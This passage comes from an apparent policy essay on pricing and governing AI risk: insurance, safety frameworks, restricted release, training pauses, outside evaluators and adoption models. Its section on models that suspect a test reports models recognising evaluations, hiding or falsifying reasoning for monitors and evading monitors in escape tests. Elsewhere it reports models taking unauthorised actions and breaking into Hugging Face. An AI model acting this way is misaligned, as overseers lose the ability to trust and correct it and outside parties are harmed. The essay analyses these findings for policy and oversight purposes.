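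Monitoring can lower the price far more than a looser promise can. Suppose the vendor checks samples of the tool's work and always corrects a problem within three months. The harder documents would then cause 1,750 errors in the year, and the insurer would pay nothing. The new format would cause 2,125 errors, and the insurer would pay $12,500. The insurer's expected payment would fall from $17,500 to $625.

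The insurer can do this calculation because the task is narrow. The invoices are similar, someone can check the tool's answers, and a typical mistake costs about the same each time. Barker, a Munich Re customer, values luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. Barker promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise, so there is little room for dispute over the size of the loss.

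The parties still need to choose the right measure. Data Science Conversations mentions a guarantee of 99.9% performance in detecting card fraud. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that approved every payment would also be right 99.9% of the time. A useful guarantee would state how many frauds the system catches and how many honest customers it blocks.

*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the two insurers would offer AI vendors up to €15 million in cover. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the insurers set the threshold separately for each risk. Munich Re argues that guarantees reassure buyers who would otherwise insist on long trials, which is plausible but also a sales pitch.

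A hospital could use such a guarantee to cover part of its risk. The vendor of a diagnostic tool might promise that a second radiologist will disagree with the tool on no more than 3% of scans. The hospital would still need malpractice insurance for a $20 million failure, but a rising rate of disagreement would be a sign to the hospital and its insurer that the tool was getting worse, possibly before anyone was seriously hurt.

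### Could an insurer price a general-purpose agent?

For both robotaxis on city streets and invoice-reading software sold with a guarantee, someone counts every use, and most failures are soon discovered. The typical loss is modest, and the parties know what counts as a failure and who pays for it. The system and its surroundings also change slowly enough for last year's record to be useful.

The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests charging AI insurance premiums per call to the model or per decision. These are easy to count, but the expected loss can vary widely from one call to another. Suppose a company's AI agent drafts emails and pays suppliers, making a million calls a year. Of these, 990,000 are drafts, with a 1% chance of a mistake that costs $5, and 10,000 are payments, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that costs $50,000. The expected loss is about 10 cents a call. If the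 number of payments rises to 50,000 and the total stays at a million, the expected loss triples to about 30 cents a call. An insurer that charged a flat rate per call would collect the same premium as before and learn of the added risk only through claims.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Unlike a car crash, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years. Few companies record how often their clerks make the same mistakes, so there may be no human error rate to compare with the agent's. A company can also connect its agent to a bank account in an afternoon, whereas Waymo needed years to move from city streets to freeways.

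An insurer might still cover one of the agent's jobs. If the company lets the agent approve supplier invoices only up to $500, and an employee checks a random 1,000 of them each month, the insurer can estimate the error rate and knows the most a single mistake can cost. A daily limit on total payments would limit the loss from a fault that approved every invoice at once. The company would have to bear the losses from the agent's other mistakes itself, or find an insurer willing to cover them with much less evidence.

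## How do developers decide on release when they cannot bound the risk?

A company can limit its AI agent to invoices below $500. The developer of the underlying model has a harder choice, because releasing a general-purpose model opens it to almost any use, including harmful ones nobody has tried. The largest developers therefore have safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They also list the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs.

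Tests for dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, so a framework needs a rule for doubtful cases. One rule is to add safeguards once tests show that the model is dangerous. A stricter rule is to add them unless tests show that it is not.

### Showing a danger or ruling it out

Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $10 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The safeguards are worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster without them is above 0.1%.

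| Credible yearly chance of disaster | Safeguards if tests must show the danger | Safeguards unless tests rule the danger out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.05% | No | No |
| 0.01% to 1% (best estimate 0.05%) | No | Yes |
| 0.3% to 1% | Yes | Yes |

The rules lead to different decisions only when the range includes 0.1%. In that case, a developer that acts on its best estimate expects to lose $5 million a year without safeguards, so it does not buy them. At 1% the expected loss is $100 million, so developers that follow the worst-case rule or must rule out the danger do buy them. A developer that waits for proof in effect decides by the lowest credible probability.

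The rules also give developers different incentives to test. A developer that must act only on proof of danger can avoid adding safeguards by not testing for it. If the developer must instead use safeguards until it rules the danger out, it has a reason to test, because without tests the risk stays uncertain and the safeguards remain mandatory.

In 2025 Anthropic had a stricter rule, which required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. Tests had shown Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, but the next model, Claude Opus 4, performed clearly better on them. Anthropic wrote in its full report that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution.

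Under the basic safeguards, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Opus 4, it added separate programs that check prompts and answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed.

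These precautions were a fairly small burden. Anthropic expected them to raise computing costs moderately and wrongly block some questions, and it could drop them if later tests showed the model didn't need them. Anthropic would have found the same rule much harder to follow if the only available precaution had been to cancel Opus 4.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, although its written rules seem to require more proof than the other company's. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" level of capability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology at release, even though it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

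### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Mythos, only to a limited group of technology, finance and security organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software under Project Glasswing. Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the fallout from such abilities, for economies, public safety and national security, "could be severe".

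Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had the dangerous ability, but there was little doubt that Mythos had dangerous cyberattack skills. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it performed strongly in tests of those skills. The ambiguity was about how much damage attackers would do with the model and how quickly everyone else could repair their software.

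A restricted release deals with both. When the hospital in the running example tried its diagnostic tool on a tenth of its patients, it took on a tenth of the risk. A developer that chooses its users can do better by picking those least likely to misuse the model and most able to fix what it finds. Even a developer that plans for the worst case might accept such a release.

The restriction probably gained Anthropic less time than it hoped. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that the UK institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, did about as well on the same tests. Holding the model back also had a commercial benefit. A commentator in Insurance Times thought Anthropic was describing a real jump in ability in a way that helped its image as the responsible company. The commentator considered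 the concern of banks and regulators better evidence than anything Anthropic said.

Two months later, the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of users. According to Insurance Journal, Anthropic announced on 12 June that an export control order had suspended all foreigners' access to Mythos and to Claude Fable, a more heavily secured model. Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A developer may therefore be unsure both what a model might do and who will be allowed to use it.

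### Delays and pauses in late 2026

Anthropic has delayed model releases, starting with its first model. Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe it was.

In the summer of 2026, both leading developers paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an incident had forced his company to pause too, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

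Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage in full.

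Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this delay as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

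Amodei's essay argues that building AI differs from rolling dice because developers' choices change the odds. More time can therefore help developers protect the weights, which makes theft less likely, and run more tests, which show how likely a failure is. Only the testing reduces ambiguity, and Anthropic's stated reasons for the six-week delay are mostly about making harm less likely.

Some employees doubt that any of this is enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new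 models. The interviews show that well-informed people disagree, which is itself a form of ambiguity, but such a small, anonymous sample cannot establish how common these views are.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In the theory of non-participation, by contrast, an investor who stays out of the market holds a safe asset. A developer that trains a model and never releases it can still have the weights stolen or lose control of the model on its own computers. Delaying training is therefore closer to staying out of the market than withholding release is.

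Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters who built the model think this is slightly too low. Anthropic can keep improving its methods while it waits. The wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would postpone full automation by about two months.

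All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also measure how much later dangerous models arrive, whereas Anthropic's main aim was to make its next model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks of good security work could therefore be very valuable even if it didn't delay dangerous models at all.

Outsiders cannot easily check how Anthropic spends the time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway.

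### What can outside evaluators learn?

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company. They would have roughly the same access as an employee, and would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

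Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If the delay lasts a few months, the company may have replaced the model before the findings are published.

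Both companies chose their own evaluators. Factories in Gujarat once chose their own pollution auditors in the same way, and those auditors under-reported the pollution. The evaluators' right to publish is some protection, since an evaluator that finds a serious problem can tell the public as well as the company.

Evaluators with this access can probably narrow the range of credible failure rates more than outside testers can. Suppose a developer's staff give a model 100,000 tasks in a month, and the evaluators find 20 cases in the logs where it took an unauthorised action. They then have an observed rate of one in 5,000 from real work. But if all 20 cases were trivial, the evaluators would learn little about how often the model would do something catastrophic. They could also be quite certain that a company follows its safety plan without knowing whether the plan is good enough.

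More companies will soon have auditors. In September the White House and AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

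Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure that avoids arbitrary judgements. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI laws should not protect a developer from lawsuits, which puts him at odds with supporters of safe harbours.

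### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which is a problem for evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes an alignment evaluation of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Now suppose the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of those cases, and that its behaviour in them does not predict its behaviour at other times. That leaves 40 informative tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate when it does not suspect a test is about 7%. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would lower that bound only to about 4%.

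The example assumes the worst about the 960 tests. A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. It might also be suspicious just as often in real use, in which case the tests are a fair sample. How well the tests represent real use depends on how much the model's suspicions differ between the two and whether they change its behavior. Evaluators usually know neither of these things, so a clean result leaves more ambiguity than one would expect from the number of tests.

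Researchers used to get some help from the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals. When it told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched only their actions, recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones. Some people who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

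A developer's test results can improve from one model to the next while the range of plausible failure rates stays the same or widens.

### Why a developer might release anyway

Developers that delay a release out of caution can lose their lead when rivals are close. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up a substantial part of a lead.

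The worst-case rule can also favour releasing over waiting. Suppose that whichever of two developers releases first will supply nearly all the customers. Each thinks its own model has up to a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's up to a 3% chance because the rival is less careful. Each then prefers to release first, because if it waits, nearly all the customers will get the rival's model. If each could be sure that the other would wait, both might use the time to lower their models' worst-case risk to 1%. Like the hospital that doesn't know how many diagnoses its doctors miss, a cautious decision-maker may act because it is unsure how bad the alternative is.

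In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had also argued that a pause by one laboratory would merely change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so. Verification is difficult because, as the company put it, "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

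The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models, and each developer can easily believe that it is the careful one. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. On that view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

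Competition can outweigh ambiguity about risk, but it did not always do so in 2026, and it sometimes rewards caution. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them so. Anthropic also announced its November delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had strong reason to reassure investors about growth.

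### What restricted release does to insurers

Holding a model back may protect the public but leave insurers with less information. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned in June 2026 that if restricted models become normal and independent evaluators cannot test them, insurers will price uncertainty rather than risk. The broker predicted that this "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both", according to Risk & Insurance. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, said in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) that without good evaluation the market might treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. More customers would then depend on the same few models, which would increase correlated losses.

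The most direct effect is probably on cyber insurance. An insurer can price coverage for a hospital's diagnostic tool without testing Mythos, but it needs to know how quickly attackers with a similar model could break into the hospital's computers. According to data cited in Gallagher Re's report, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. An insurer that relies on claims from 2018 will badly underestimate that danger.

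General release would not solve the problem, because the standard tests of public models are also of little use to insurers. Some leading models score 95% or more on these tests, so the scores do little to distinguish them, and they do not show how a model fails or whether it would fail for many customers at once. Developers can also restrict a model and still let outsiders test it. The UK institute tested Mythos, and insurers could use the results of such tests without having the model themselves. A developer could give the same access to an evaluator working for insurers, at much less risk to the public than a general release.

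### Putting numbers on disasters that have not happened

No insurer has claims data on the worst things a frontier model might do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes using imagined disasters instead. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the estimates. The teams then repeat the process.

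The US terrorism insurance programme offers a precedent for part of this. The Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so each insurer can add up the buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. The Treasury doesn't ask insurers to estimate how likely such an attack is.

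To combine the scenarios, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which disasters strike at random and each causes a loss of random size:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}Z_i$$

*N*(*t*) is the number of disasters up to time *t*, and *Z* is the loss from each. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of disasters times the average loss per disaster. With three made-up scenarios, the sum might look like this.

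| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to an AI model stops thousands of businesses | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Attack shuts down a national payment system | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The total is $160 million a year. An analyst who used only the past record of frontier models would put it at zero, because no such model has yet contributed to any of these kinds of disaster. Writing out the steps can also calm exaggerated fears. If the epidemic requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%, which may be lower than someone hearing the story would first guess.

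But more than half of the total comes from the scenario the underwriters know least about. If its true chance is one in 1,000, the total rises to $1.06 billion. Underwriters cannot check their estimate against experience, as they can with car crashes, and an earlier experiment may be out of date. Carpenter and colleagues cite a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. About a year later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model needed stronger safeguards against such misuse.

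The method's main weakness is that it counts only the disasters somebody has thought of, so a scenario nobody has written adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate this deeper ambiguity. A developer can therefore hope to rule out a named danger, such as help with a biological weapon, but not every danger at once. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, for example, covered only weapons of mass destruction and theft of the model, not the kind of unauthorised actions that led the company to pause training a year later.

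## When does reducing ambiguity do harm?

When underwriters put a probability on a disaster that has never happened, others may treat the guess as a measurement. Reducing ambiguity can also do harm when the estimates are good, because a firm that no longer fears a loss may take less care, or may adopt a system that mainly endangers other people.

### False precision

The hospital in the running example adopted its diagnostic tool once tests lowered the worst credible chance of failure from 8% to 4%. If the tester overstated the results and the true chance of failure is 8%, the hospital now loses $0.6 million a year, a loss it would have avoided if it had remained unsure and not adopted the tool.

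Investors made a mistake of this kind before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had pooled mortgages and other loans and sold junior and senior claims on each pool. Senior claims lost money only after the junior ones were worthless. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the method with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The senior claim fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, which makes the senior claim fairly safe even though both bonds are risky, but it is 10% if the bonds always default together.

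More generally, if each bond defaults with probability *p* and the correlation between the defaults is ρ, the chance that the senior claim fails is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Small errors in either number greatly change the senior claim's risk. A correlation of 0.1 instead of zero nearly doubles it, to 1.9%. If each bond's true chance of default is 20% instead of 10%, the risk quadruples. With three independent bonds and a claim that fails only if all three default, the same mistake multiplies the risk by eight. Banks then pooled the middle-ranking claims and divided those up again, which magnified the errors further.

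The rating agencies were used to rating company bonds, which they could judge one at a time without estimating any correlation. They gave the new claims the same letter grades. According to the rating agency Fitch, AAA bonds had a 0.19% chance of default over ten years. Coval and colleagues argue that most of the new claims could have earned high grades only if the agencies were extraordinarily sure of their estimates. About 60% of these products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with under 1% of company bonds. In 2007 the investment bank Merrill Lynch put together 30 AAA claims on pools of this kind, and 27 later fell to "junk".

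An AI vendor could make the same error by treating its safeguards as independent. Suppose its tool misses 10% of dangerous tumours, and a second AI model checks the results and also misses 10%. A certificate that multiplied the two rates would state a combined miss rate of 1%. But if both are versions of the same model, they may overlook the same tumours, and the true rate could be close to 10%.

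Bad incentives explain part of what went wrong. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had let Wall Street influence their analysis. The three largest rating agencies' yearly revenue rose from under $3 billion to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly from rating complex products. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) expects the same problem with licensed AI verifiers if developers choose and pay them.

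But Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, point out that more than 80% of the claims had been rated by two or three agencies, which left less room to shop for a lenient agency. They put much of the blame on statistical models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting at once in a weak economy. Because the products were so alike, one mistake in a model affected many of them. Paying AI auditors from a central fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, would remove the conflict of interest but would not stop auditors from all making the same honest mistake.

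When many organizations rely on the same assessment, one mistake can affect all of them at once. For example, 100 hospitals might be considering a bad tool that would cost each of them $0.6 million a year. If each hospital runs its own test and has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the tool, about 16 adopt it and together lose $9.6 million a year. The other 84 don't, and comparing the two groups may reveal the problem. If all 100 rely on one certifier with the same 16% chance of error, the average loss is still $9.6 million a year. Usually no hospital adopts the tool, but about one time in six they all do and together lose $60 million a year.

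A central certifier normally has more data than any single hospital, so it makes fewer mistakes. If its chance of error is 2%, the average loss falls to $1.2 million, though a mistake still costs $60 million. Relying on the certifier is probably a good trade for the hospitals, but less so for an insurer that covers all of them and sets its premiums based on the certificate. A second certifier would help only if it tested the tool in a different way.

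Correcting the error can also do harm. The Senate investigators concluded that the credit rating agencies' mass downgrades set off the collapse of the market for mortgage securities, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. If hospitals' insurers all required the same certificate for an AI tool, withdrawing the certificate could force every hospital to stop using the tool in the same week, including those with no good substitute.

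Weil's remedy is to have insurers judge the risk, since they lose money when they are wrong. Evidence from the early nuclear industry gives this some support. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government study put it at once in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate meant one incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the truth, even though they had very little data.

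Having money at stake does not always produce good estimates, however. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on many of the highly rated claims and needed a government rescue in September 2008. Weil also accepts that in an extreme catastrophe an insurer has no more to lose than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt long before paying for all the harm. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

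None of this justifies withholding risk information from hospitals. A certifier can state the range its tests support, the model version it tested and the number of cases. If that range is 1% to 12%, a cautious hospital will not adopt the model, which is an appropriate result of certification.

### Less care once someone else pays

In the earlier example, an uninsured hospital would pay $0.15 million a year for a second radiologist to cut its expected losses by $0.2 million. With full insurance at a flat premium of $0.52 million, the hospital would save nothing by hiring the radiologist. If the insurer checked for a second radiologist and halved the premium when there was one, the hospital would save $0.26 million on its premium and would again choose to hire. The effect of insurance on precautions therefore depends on whether the insurer can observe them and adjusts the premium accordingly.

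In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward them with lower premiums, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that insurers mostly did neither, and that although the market grew, it did little to strengthen customers' security.

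Insurers relied on long questionnaires to assess a company's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it was switched off on some old accounts. Since insurers could not tell good security from bad, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. An insurer that demanded a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

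*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers sometimes reduced their customers' liability instead of their risk. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers could use the record in court. Insurance can therefore increase ambiguity, because without that record nobody learns which precautions fail. CSIS also cites Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that insurers may have helped to finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

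This evidence shows that insurers failed to make companies more careful, but not that insured companies became less careful. Researchers could establish that only by comparing them with similar uninsured companies. Cyber insurance may have had little effect on how careful companies were.

Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, is more hopeful. Cyber insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses and broadly agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) likewise finds that insurers' advice improved as more data came in. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, argues that insurers have not used the claims process to hold customers to the precautions they promised, and that good evidence supports few of those precautions.

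Trout's general theory is that insurance improves conduct where companies were already taking too little care. The small clinic in the earlier example is worth $3 million, so a $20 million failure would cost its owners only $3 million. At a 2% chance of failure, a second radiologist would save them $0.03 million a year, and they would not pay $0.15 million for one. An insurer that owed the full $20 million would save $0.2 million a year in expected claims, so it could require the clinic to hire the radiologist as a condition of cover. The large hospital already had good reason to be careful, so insurance can only preserve that care or weaken it.

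Trout sees several reasons to think AI developers are like the clinic. They could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, they are racing one another for customers, and each would pay the full cost of its safety research while rivals shared the benefits.

He also separates how carefully a company acts from how much risky activity it undertakes. Even an insurer that cannot judge a company's care may be able to limit its activity. If the diagnostic tool reads 100,000 scans a year, a premium of $0.52 million comes to $5.20 a scan. A clinic with little to lose might use the tool wherever it saved a dollar, but if it paid the premium by the scan, it would use the tool only where it saved more than $5.20.

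That works only if the premium rises with use. A bank whose premium depends on its revenue could hand ten times as many decisions to AI and pay nothing extra. Weil says insurers price workers' compensation policies on an employer's estimated payroll, then correct the premium at the end of the year. They could do the same with estimated AI use. But a flat price per scan would still discourage harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

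Workers' compensation is also Trout's best example of insurers improving safety. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though insurers were responsible for only part of the decline, because machinery and working practices were also changing for other reasons. Employers owed compensation whether or not they had been careless, so insurers had more to gain from preventing injuries than from hiding evidence.

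### Adoption that harms outsiders

People who buy toasters want safe ones because their own kitchens could burn. Weil argues that this demand keeps product testers fairly honest, but that it is much weaker for AI, which can hurt people who never bought it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage over it. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

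*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to have very harmful uses. Each sector chooses between an old technology and the new one, whose productivity grows faster. If the harmful uses emerge, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back, just as schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm students.

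Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is 20%, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After *t* quiet years, the chance that it is still to come is

$$\mu(t)=\frac{0.2e^{-0.05t}}{0.8+0.2e^{-0.05t}}$$

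This falls to 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when what it gains this year exceeds what it risks:

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta L$$

*Q*_N and *Q*_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming (5%), η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back (50%), and *L* is the present value of what it would lose by being stuck. The product μλη starts at 0.5% a year and drops to about 0.08% after 40 years without a disaster.

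Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. Under their formula, if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, the least dangerous sectors switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the least dangerous sectors switch after nine years, but the most dangerous switch after 59. Faster progress delays the switch in the most dangerous sectors because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

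Private firms adopt AI too early, because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that is ruinous for democracy, and so adopt AI before a hospital whose tool is much less dangerous to outsiders.

A tax equal to the expected damage that a firm ignores would correct this. In the slower-growth example, if a sector could do damage worth four times its output but would bear only half of it, the right tax is about 71% of its output at the start and 12% after 40 years without a disaster. Regulators would need to know the damage in each sector to set such taxes, and a single rate for all sectors cannot change the order in which they adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to let the less dangerous sectors choose freely and bar the others until the technology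 has a longer record.

The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. A fifth of EU firms already used AI in 2025, so an 18-year wait is no longer possible, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster progress should speed up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. The order of adoption seems a more useful lesson than the speed.

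The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) challenges this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when users can easily switch back.

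Both views fit some uses. Gans's reasoning applies well to a hospital's diagnostic tool, because the hospital can stop using it next month and nobody can find out which tumours it misses without using it. The reasoning applies badly to the public release of a model's weights, which nobody can undo. Learning by use also requires someone to record the harm, but many companies kept cyberattacks quiet for two decades.

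### Is hesitation a useful brake?

If firms adopt dangerous technology too early, their dislike of ambiguity might seem helpful. This dislike is strongest when a technology is new and fades as evidence builds up, so adoption would be gradual, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. No regulator would have to estimate any damage.

The trouble is that a hesitant firm looks at its own possible losses. The table compares three made-up uses of AI for adopters that follow the worst-case rule, with amounts in millions of dollars a year.

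| Use | Adopter's result, worst to best credible case | Adopter's best estimate | Result for outsiders | Adopter's decision | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool (the hospital compensates patients in full) | −0.6 to +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 | Stay out | +0.6 |
| AI that writes popular but false news stories | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.9 | −3.0 | Adopt | −2.1 |
| Trading agent that can unsettle a market | −2.0 to +1.0 | +0.2 | −1.0 | Stay out | −0.8 |

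Ambiguity aversion leads to the right decision only for the trading agent, and that is by luck. It keeps the useful diagnostic tool from being used, and it doesn't prevent the false stories, because their publisher knows well what it will earn.

Hesitation also restrains the wrong developers, because overconfident ones do not hesitate. Trout suspects that the developer most willing to race is also the one that most underestimates the chance of a catastrophe. If cautious developers hold back, they leave more of the market to that developer.

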